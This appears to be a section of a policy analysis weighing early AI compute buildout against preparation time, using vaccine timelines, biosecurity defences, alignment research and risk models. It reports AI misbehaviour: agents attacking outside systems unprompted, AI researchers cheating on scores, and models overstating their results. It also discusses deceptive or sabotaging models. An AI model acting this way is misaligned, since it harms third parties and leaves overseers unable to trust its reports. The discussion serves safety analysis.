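Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good test case because the company designed it quickly. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Moderna needed only the virus's genetic sequence to design the mRNA. Chinese scientists published the sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finalised its design two days later, according to the fact-checkers at Gigafact.

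The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time*, a presentation by a Moderna consultant (Watson, 2020), divides the preceding 63 days into 42 for manufacturing and quality testing and 21 for regulatory review and starting the trial. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration recommended emergency authorisation on 17 December, as 2 Minute Medicine reported.

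| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch for trials | 13 January–7 February | 25 |
| Quality testing, until shipment | 7–24 February | 17 |
| Regulatory review and trial start | 24 February–16 March | 21 |
| Human trials, until the advisers' vote | 16 March–17 December | 276 |
| Total | | 341 |

AI could have saved at most two days by designing the vaccine faster, because design took only 0.6% of the total time. Shortening the last step by a tenth would have saved four weeks.

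The last step is long because researchers running an efficacy trial have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Suppose 15,000 people receive a placebo, 0.5% of them fall ill each month, and statisticians need 150 cases in that group to judge the vaccine. That takes two months. Faster computers wouldn't change how quickly volunteers fall ill, but recruiting twice as many would halve the wait.

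Moderna prepared for mass production while the trials were running. In May 2020 it announced a partnership with the manufacturer Lonza to make up to a billion doses a year, and expected the first batches in July. The billion-dose target assumed 50 micrograms per dose. The authorised dose was 100 micrograms, so the same material would have made 500 million doses, enough to give 250 million people two each. AI could have helped more by finding a vaccine that worked at half the dose than by helping with the original design, since the same material would then have protected twice as many people.

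The two-day design also depended on years of earlier work. Government scientists had worked out how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine copies, and Moderna had tested other mRNA vaccines on more than 1,500 people. Design could take much longer for a less familiar virus, and AI could then save months.

### The 100 Days Mission

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was the first for Covid-19 to receive emergency authorisation, 326 days after the virus was sequenced, according to Devex. The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to shorten that time. Within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat, it aims to have accurate rapid tests, an initial treatment, and an authorised vaccine that factories are ready to make at scale.

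In January 2026, the mission's monitoring body, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that research funding for priority diseases other than Covid-19 fell 29% in the 2024 financial year. Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous assessment. The US government also cancelled 22 mRNA projects in August 2025.

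A real outbreak tested the mission four months later. On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency two days later, which started the 100-day countdown.

| Event | Days after the emergency declaration |
|---|---|
| First person receives Oxford University's vaccine | 68 |
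| First person receives Moderna's vaccine | 79 |
| Target for an authorised vaccine | 100 |
| Oxford's vaccine enters an efficacy trial | 197 |

DR Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November, the day before that efficacy trial gave its first dose of Oxford's vaccine, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

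The main delay came after the vaccine was made. The Serum Institute of India produced doses within two weeks of receiving the materials and had stockpiled 620,000 by the end of July, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*. Most of them then sat in storage for four months because nobody yet knew whether the vaccine worked.

Some of the other delays had little to do with science. IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast* notes that existing tests were designed for a different Ebola virus and at first missed this one, which delayed the response. Laboratories had samples from survivors but had trouble moving them across borders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which is funding both vaccines, describes such problems as "as much governance as logistics" in *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026).

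The programme was also short of money. CEPI's *Bundibugyo R&D Funding Appeal* (2026) put its total cost at $525 million. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about 78 times as much. In August, CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep the programme on track, according to Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026). They also thought case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support the rollout of even a working vaccine. In November, countries and agencies still had to settle who would be liable for side effects and how to share doses if the outbreak spread, according to CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026).

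The outbreak may make the mission look slower than it would be in a global pandemic. Rich countries spent far more on Covid-19 vaccines because their own citizens were dying, and they would probably do so again. Trials in a conflict zone are also harder to run. But these differences come mostly from money and politics, which more compute wouldn't change.

### What AI has shortened so far

IPPS writes that AI is cutting development times from years to months. Most of its examples come from research done before an outbreak. AI that predicts protein structures has mapped the surface proteins of a whole family of viruses, revealing previously unknown ways they enter cells. VaxSeer, a system from MIT, picked better strains for the flu vaccine than the WHO did in nine of ten seasons. Another system identifies animal viruses more likely to jump between species. CEPI plans an AI platform that would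 combine data from every stage of vaccine development.

There is much less evidence that AI has shortened an emergency response. In its account of the first 100 days, CEPI credits earlier research, adaptable vaccine technologies and networks of laboratories arranged in advance, and doesn't mention AI. Moderna first gave its Bundibugyo vaccine to a volunteer about 13 weeks after cases were first reported to the WHO, compared with 11 weeks for its Covid-19 vaccine in 2020. Oxford took under 12 weeks, down from about 16 for Covid-19. The two outbreaks differ too much for a reliable comparison, but six years of rapid AI progress didn't produce an obvious acceleration.

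AI could save far more time if it made long efficacy trials unnecessary. Researchers look for correlates of protection, which are measurable signs of immunity such as a certain level of antibodies. If regulators trust such a sign, they can authorise a vaccine after blood tests on a few hundred people instead of waiting for thousands to be exposed. Regulators already accept something like this for updates to proven vaccines, and Moderna went from a change of Covid-19 strain to approval in nine weeks. The University of Oxford and the Ellison Institute are using AI to predict correlates from trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

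This is the best argument for compute in vaccine development, because it could remove months from the longest step. But the prediction still needs data from real people, which nobody has on the first day of a new virus. It also saves no time until regulators will rely on it.

Another way to save time is to run the early trials before an outbreak. Scientists have known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but when the outbreak began, the vaccines made specifically for it had only limited laboratory and animal data. The efficacy trial started in October with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against a related virus. Oxford's vaccine could have been included from the start if someone had paid for a small safety trial years earlier. AI can design candidate vaccines for many more viruses, but each would still need such a trial, and few companies will pay for a vaccine against a disease that may never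 return.

### Defences that need no discovery

Some defences work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A well-fitting mask filters particles from the air whichever virus they carry. At an assumed $20 each, reusable masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $1 billion, about a fortieth of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. Equipping 20 million rooms with filters or ultraviolet lamps to clean the air would cost $20 billion, at an assumed $1,000 a room, and would take electricians years.

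Neither would have helped much against Bundibugyo, since Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids. They are a precaution against airborne diseases, which are the most likely to cause a pandemic.

In early-warning sequencing, laboratories regularly read the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers and look for anything unfamiliar. Unlike the tests that missed Bundibugyo, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the virus in advance. AI can help interpret the data and recognise signs of genetic engineering. Moulange thinks tools that trace a pathogen to its source are among the few in biology that clearly favour defence, because the fear of being caught deters attackers and the tools don't help them. But someone has to collect the samples every week, even in years without an outbreak.

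Companies that make synthetic DNA can use ordinary computers to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The main weakness is that an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check, so governments have to make screening universal. AI design tools may also produce dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in the database. Screeners will need AI of their own to catch those, but running it will take only a tiny share of the chips that already exist.

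| Defence | Works against an unknown pathogen? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled masks | Yes, if it is airborne | Money |
| Cleaner indoor air | Yes, if it is airborne | Money and installation |
| Early-warning sequencing | Yes | Money and sample collection |
| Screening of DNA orders | Partly | Laws that cover every supplier |
| Stockpiled vaccines | Rarely | Money, and guessing the right disease |

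The last row shows how slowly people can act even when they already have the product. After two international emergencies over mpox, a global vaccine stockpile was launched only in September 2026, according to Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026). The Ebola stockpile could be used faster, and by late August 70,000 doses of Ervebo had been released from it to the Congo. But African health officials cited in IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) said there was no reliable evidence yet that Ervebo prevented Bundibugyo disease.

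### What AI gives an attacker

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its coming models would probably give meaningful help to a novice trying to build a biological weapon, if someone broke the models' safeguards. Moulange notes that people have broken such safeguards repeatedly. Frontier models that year crossed the thresholds at which OpenAI and Anthropic require stronger protections. Assessments cited by IPPS in January 2026 found that almost one in four of the most advanced biological AI tools also raised immediate concerns about misuse.

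These findings are warnings and don't measure how many novices would succeed. A company has good reason to set its threshold low, because waiting for proof would be reckless. Moulange also points out that researchers often test how much AI helps students with laboratory work, and he would like to see the same trials for expert defenders. Without those trials, nobody can say whether attackers or defenders gain more.

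A supporter of building early could reply that attackers face physical steps as well. They have to obtain materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work and avoid being caught, and a chatbot can't do any of this for them. Moulange says defenders' one advantage is their access to knowledge and materials, because they can work openly and have far more money. AI reduces their advantage in knowledge but leaves much of the rest. So a biological attack should follow a new AI capability more slowly than a cyberattack does, and governments can lengthen the delay by controlling materials.

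Attackers have much less physical work to do, however. An attacker has to make one pathogen, which then copies itself. Defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect people, and any new ones, and may need billions of doses.

The attacker's physical steps also support the argument for a buildout less than they seem to. Suppose an attacker needs two years of laboratory work after AI supplies some missing knowledge. Those two years widen the safety margin. But at the current pace, 10% more compute for frontier developers would supply the knowledge 13 days sooner, so the attacker would start and finish 13 days sooner. The margin would shrink by 13 days unless protection also arrived earlier. Only an attacker who was waiting for something else, such as equipment, would gain less time.

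Protection would hardly arrive earlier, since a new model wouldn't make builders fit air filters faster. Work on a vaccine against an engineered virus usually can't start until someone has found the virus, and 10% more compute would then cut a few hours from a two-day design. For a modest buildout, the margin in biology therefore probably shrinks by between zero and 13 days. That estimate would be too pessimistic if AI made most efficacy trials unnecessary or helped produce vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, because either could save months or years.

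The case for building compute early is stronger for natural pandemics than for deliberate attacks, because faster AI doesn't make natural pandemics arrive sooner. Any time saved on a vaccine is therefore a gain. Even so, the people fighting Ebola in 2026 were mostly waiting for trial results and money.

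## Alignment research as a defence that needs both compute and time

Researchers who try to align AI systems with people's intentions do nearly all of their work on computers. Extra chips should therefore help them more than they help vaccine makers, who also need trial volunteers and factories. But the systems alignment researchers study are also the threat. They can learn more about how AI goes wrong from a stronger model, but a stronger model can also do more damage when it goes wrong.

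In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff an unreleased model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. The company then used those failures to write new tests, improve its alignment training and monitor whole tasks instead of single steps. Researchers would have learned less from a model that gave up sooner, because it would have had fewer chances to misbehave.

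### A threat with no access lag

Defenders against cyberattacks gain some time because most attackers have to wait for a capability to spread. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company that built it, as soon as it exists, so the access lag is zero. Researchers therefore have to start on an earlier, weaker model. If they can begin useful work *G* months before the dangerous model arrives, and the work takes *H* months, the safety margin is

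$$M=G-H$$

If alignment researchers can learn what they need only from the dangerous model itself, their head start, *G*, is zero, and protection arrives late by *H*, the number of months their work takes. If they can start 24 months before that model arrives and need 18, they have six months to spare. Faster AI progress shortens their head start, but it may also shorten the time they need.

### The case for acceleration

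Supporters of faster progress say it can greatly shorten alignment research. Researchers need capable models to study, because weak ones don't deceive anyone or carry out long plans. They also need compute to train test models and run experiments on them. AI systems can increasingly do some of the research themselves. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company aims to have one by March 2028.

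*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research group Forethought, suggests that bringing alignment up to the required standard in time might be practically impossible without automation, but might only require devoting enough compute if the research is automated. Forethought adds that developers would have to automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research, which a general compute buildout doesn't guarantee.

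Alignment research also helps people judge how dangerous AI is. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that experiments can help people decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches self-improving systems. On this view, stronger models are useful even when they reveal a problem nobody can yet solve.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but can't stop. By September 2026 he wanted to slow AI progress down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The other is that a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, without being asked to.

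The evidence for the first reason was mixed when Amodei wrote. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no speedup as of August. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before supports Amodei, at least for his own company. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hopes for a slowdown.

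Amodei still thinks the pause many people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

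If Amodei is right, the value of a year of research depends on which models researchers have. Suppose a year of work on 2023's models removes 2% of the remaining risk, and a year on today's models removes 30%. Researchers would then need almost 18 years with the 2023 models to reduce risk as much as they can in one year with today's. Hurrying through 2023 and slowing down in 2027 would therefore be safer than doing the reverse, even if dangerous AI arrived on the same date either way.

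This is a good reason to have built early, but it is also a reason not to hurry now. A data centre approved today will probably open in late 2028, and if it speeds up frontier models, it will shorten the period Amodei considers most valuable. Its chips could still help if developers used them to study existing models instead of training stronger ones, but that would require a rule or a promise in addition to the data centre.

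The valuable period may not last, either. Once a model can deceive the researchers studying it, or sabotage research it is helping with, they may learn less from each further experiment. Waiting also adds risk, because people keep using imperfect models in the meantime. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk that builds up every month a model is in use from the risk that comes with each gain in capability. A slower pace increases the first kind and leaves the second unchanged, so it is worthwhile only if researchers learn enough in the extra months to offset the added risk.

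### What a pause in 2023 could have used

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 an OpenAI research project produced the first results that made him confident of scaling up reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to take in that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. So at least one company had an early version of today's models to study, although the public debating a pause did not know about it.

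Theoretical work may not need a strong model. A forum post, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, asks whether alignment requires 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Neither more people nor more chips would shorten such work by much. If alignment does require it, a year in 2023 was about as useful for it as a year today, and the comparison with bacteria is misleading. Nobody has shown that alignment requires serial research of this kind, but Amodei's argument assumes that it doesn't.

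Institutions could also have used the time for measures that don't depend on having a model from 2026. Amodei's first step is for companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and he points out that bank supervisors already work this way. Larsen and Dean want developers to log every job on their chips and let an auditor check the totals. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the government to help develop technology for verifying what AI chips are doing.

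A pause in 2023 would have given institutions more time, but it isn't clear that they would have used it, because they would have had less reason to. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to prepare ways of controlling the pace of AI development, after they had watched AI take over much of their own work.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more optimistic than most people who want a slowdown. He writes that developers and governments can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

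In the AI Futures Project's reply the next day, Lifland said that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The project's members don't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with companies planning to use AI to speed up safety research. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown Lifland describes, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there.

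Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, goes further and compares developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, who he thinks has to stop. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but after reading the commitments, which included a delay to Anthropic's next training run, he decided that 85 was closer.

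Part of this dispute is about how much safety is enough. If a year or two cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 10%, Amodei could correctly say that the risk had fallen greatly, and Lifland that it was still far from very small. They also disagree about what work is needed. Amodei puts his hopes in careful training, better tools for looking inside models, and companies willing to hold a model back. The AI Futures Project thinks researchers still don't know how to solve the main problem, in which case care alone won't be enough.

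Alignment research is unfinished, so nobody knows how long it will take. The best available evidence covers only how much of that research AI can already do.

### AI does well when there is a score

The most encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They chose ten common failures, such as deceiving or flattering users, for which good tests already exist. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked the score before trying again.

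The best methods reduced all ten failures on a test that the AI researchers had never seen, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

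But the humans got only one attempt, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They also caught the AI cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and they excluded those runs.

The experiments used very few chips. At half an hour each, the 150 training runs for each failure take 75 chip-hours, or 750 for all ten failures. Colossus 2 could do that in about two seconds. Scoring the models took more, and running five AI researchers for 48 hours cost about $960 per failure, but research on this scale doesn't need a new data centre.

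IFP describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time, five to seven days. IFP calls this project open-ended, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists what seems to be the same experiment among the verifiable tasks, because a program could score each attempt automatically.

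### Why work that is easy to score comes first

If a computer can reliably score the results, an AI can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works. Developers can also train it on such tasks by rewarding each success, so it improves fastest on them. Without a reliable score, a person has to judge each result. The AI then has to wait for that judgement, and training rewards it for producing whatever the person approves of.

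In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AISI (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, from fuzzy ones, which don't. They argue that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. Researchers trying to make a model better at programming can train it, test it and try again the same day. But they can't put a very capable model in a position to seize power and watch whether it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real case.

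The difference could reduce the safety margin even if AI speeds up both kinds of research. Suppose AI can do 70% of capabilities work and 40% of alignment work, and does its part five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research becomes about 2.3 times as fast and alignment research about 1.5 times. In the earlier example, the 24 months before the dangerous model arrives shrink to 10.6 and the 18 months of alignment work shrink to 12.2, so the researchers finish nearly two months late instead of six months early.

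Those percentages are invented, and the gap between the fields can change. Chen and colleagues could automate work on deception because other researchers had already built tests for it. Forethought recommends building more such tests, since a clear score speeds up automation in any field. People can build them without waiting for better models. But a test only helps if it measures the right thing, and choosing what to measure is one of the fuzzy tasks.

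### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI performs when it has no score to improve. They took the main questions from two research papers that hadn't been published yet and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

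The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like the human authors' own, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious goals. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

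The agents also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. More compute would not have helped them, because they lacked the judgment to tell that their work wasn't finished.

Epoch AI got a similar result in October with a task that did have a score but required a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement and repeated near-identical runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' reports made the results look better than they were, so researchers had to check everything.

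Both studies are small, and the models they tested are already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Owen and Bye stress how fast models are improving. Neither study concerned alignment, so they don't show that AI helps safety research less than capabilities research. They suggest that AI is still poor at the open-ended parts of both kinds of research, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think alignment has more of them.

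OpenAI's internal figures are consistent with this. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its human researchers worked, but hardly any of their output was high-level planning. People had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. By November, the agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They did well at checking training runs but failed three quarters of the complex programming tasks involved in running models efficiently.

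### Mistakes that look like progress

Automated alignment research could also make people less safe by convincing them that a dangerous model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would. In one of their examples, an agent names a file in a way that lets the model work out that it is being tested.

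Another worry is that people may treat related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. But if half of each test's failures come from one assumption that all five share, they all miss the model whenever that assumption is wrong, which raises the chance to about 10%. Copies of one AI, with the same training, are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand of their studies may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

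In other sciences, researchers can recover from such errors because someone eventually finds them. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, then did better experiments and dropped the idea. In alignment, a company might discover its mistake only after it has deployed the model. Extra time helps in a way that extra compute doesn't, because it gives people a chance to check results and argue about them.

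### How much compute goes to safety

Developers don't routinely publish how they divide their compute, so most of the available figures are promises, proposals or assumptions. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The following year Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that developers should spend at least a third of their R&D budgets on AI safety and ethical use. Gan cites both, and assumes in his model that safety gets 5%. Amodei says only that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI.

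| Source | Share for safety | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by then | Promise |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% of R&D budgets | Proposal |
| Gan | 5% of all compute | Assumption |
| Larsen and Dean | 4% for research, 4% for misuse filters | Made-up example |

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed amount of compute at a fast-growing company. If "secured" meant roughly the 0.2 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2023, a fifth of that would be about 2% of what it had two years later.

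The figures also depend on what counts as safety. Larsen and Dean would count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This gives a lower safety share than a looser definition of safety would.

The share of compute that goes to safety may matter more than the total. Gan assumes that a developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. With that split, a developer that expands from 100 units of compute to 110 gives safety 0.5 more units and capabilities research 5 more. It could instead move 0.5 units from customers to safety, which wouldn't speed up capabilities research.

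Gan, an economist, simulated a larger shift of this kind. In his model, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases the accumulated hazard roughly halves, and dangerous capabilities arrive no sooner. The numbers are based on judgments about risk, so they are illustrations of the trade-off, not predictions. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, not the amount, so a larger buildout with the same split can't help safety research in his model.

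Without that assumption, a buildout could help. Frontier compute has been growing at least 2.5-fold a year, so 10% more equals about five weeks of normal growth. Alignment research that was waiting only for chips would finish about five weeks sooner, provided safety teams got their share of the new chips. Dangerous capabilities would arrive about 13 days sooner, so the margin would widen by about three weeks. If chips accounted for only a quarter of the wait, the research would finish about nine days sooner and the margin would shrink by four days. The margin would stay the same if chips accounted for a little over a third of the wait.

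For now, most alignment research is probably below that point. Chen and colleagues needed very few chips, and the agents in the open-ended study couldn't use the budget they had. This could change if AI did most of the research, since AI researchers run on chips, but people would still need time to check whether the results were right.

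## What lost preparation time costs and what delay costs

Premise 4 is that the safety gained by building early outweighs the preparation time lost. Testing it requires estimating how much safer each extra year would make the arrival of very powerful AI, and how much harm the world would suffer during the delay. Published estimates of both differ by factors of ten or more, and people also disagree about which harms to count.

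### What a year of preparation contains

In an extra year, engineers could replace old equipment, hospitals could stock masks, researchers could run safety experiments, and governments could pass laws and negotiate treaties. More people or machines would greatly speed up some of this work, but other steps have to happen in sequence, so extra staff can't make up for a year lost on them.

| Work | What more people or machines speed up | What still takes time |
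|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Finding flaws, drafting repairs | Approval, testing on live systems |
| Vaccine trials | Recruiting volunteers, analysing results | Waiting to see who falls ill |
| Alignment research | Experiments that don't depend on one another | Ideas that build on earlier results |
| Technical standards | Drafting, trial runs | Agreement among companies and regulators |
| Laws | Drafting, expert advice | Consultation, votes, time to comply |
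| Treaties | Technology for checking compliance | Negotiation, ratification |

Some of these waits are fixed by law. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Its terms required 65 countries to ratify it, followed by a wait of 180 days, so it did not take effect until April 1997. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties starting later.

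Losing a year of preparation matters more in some cases than in others, because a law protects nobody until it is in force. Suppose a law on AI security takes three years to pass and put into practice. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in three and a half years, a buildout that brings it forward by a year makes the law six months too late. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in two years, the law would be too late even without the buildout.

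Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that some side effects of a technology become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use it. Giving a medicine to ten times as many patients reveals its rare side effects sooner, but not the ones that take five years to develop.

Research falls somewhere in between. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects progress on alignment to speed up as the field grows, because many researchers can work on separate parts of the problem at once, though each may become less productive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an equation for this. If a developer multiplies the share of its compute that goes to safety by *k*, safety knowledge grows faster by a factor of

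$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{k}$$

Half of the learning, such as what a company notices while customers use its models, needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns to compute. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 100%, a 20-fold increase, therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast overall.

The curve is an assumption, but if it held for the amount of compute as well as the share, 10% more compute would save a safety team about nine days on a year's work. The same increase across a frontier developer's research brings dangerous capabilities forward by about 13 days.

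Diminishing returns also set a minimum time for the safety research as a whole. In Gan's main example, that research has to cut the monthly danger from the final model by a factor of 57, which is nearly six halvings. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes about three months, so the developer needs at least 17 months. If the research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the developer needs almost three years.

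### How much risk a year removes

McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligent AI built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He also guessed that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. If progress is steady, each year of alignment work would remove one percentage point of risk.

Gan uses a much higher figure for a year at the start of takeoff, a 35-percentage-point cut in the chance of catastrophe. The figure comes from an AI Futures Project example in which the chance of catastrophe during takeoff falls from 75% to 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this scheme as a 12-month pause.

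In Gan's model, an extra month of safety research is worth

$$v=mA-w$$

*A* is the total remaining danger, *m* is roughly the fraction of it that a month's research removes, and *w* is the danger of running existing models for that month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which converts to a probability of $1-e^{-A}$, so a 75% chance corresponds to *A* = 1.386. At the start of takeoff, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, which makes a month worth about 0.117.

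Later months are worth less. By month 16 of an 18-month takeoff, *v* is negative, because the existing models have become dangerous to keep running and little danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. Waiting until there are stronger models to study can still be worthwhile. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learned earlier stops being useful, the best time to start a year-long pause moves to about month nine. Either change alone moves the best starting time by about two months at most.

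The 35 points depend on two guesses, how dangerous takeoff is and how productive safety research is. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of only 5–10%. Putting a lower risk and a lower productivity into Gan's equations gives these values for the same year:

| Chance of catastrophe without the extra year | Risk removed, at Gan's productivity | Risk removed, at a tenth of it |
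|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 points | 3 points |
| 5% | 3 points | 0.4 points |

### Transition risk and background risk

Transition risk is the one-time risk of catastrophe from the transition to very powerful AI, whenever it happens. Background risk is the yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes before that transition. McAleese calls them step risk and state risk, terms he takes from Bostrom. Delay gives people time to reduce transition risk, but it also exposes them for longer to background risk that a well-behaved superintelligence might have ended.

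To compare them, McAleese uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics. Together these come to about 0.003 percentage points a year. If a year of alignment work removes one percentage point of transition risk, waiting a year avoids about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

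Ord's estimates for other new technologies are much higher: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 for other risks of human origin. Together they come to about 8% a century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if the risk is evenly spread. Someone who accepts these figures has a stronger reason to hurry, because a superintelligence might help people get through these dangers more safely.

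McAleese calls this reordering, and objects that it leaves less time to solve alignment. Governments could get the same order by slowing down the other technologies. AI may also bring some of those technologies forward, as it could in biology, and then building AI sooner wouldn't avoid the danger. So only part of the 0.08 points counts as background risk that AI would end.

### A break-even rule for risk

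Suppose a buildout brings very powerful AI forward by Δ years. Each year of preparation would have removed *r* percentage points of transition risk. The background risk that AI would end is *b* points a year, and defences that exist only because of the buildout remove *s* points. Considering risk alone, early building makes the world safer when

$$s+b\Delta>r\Delta$$

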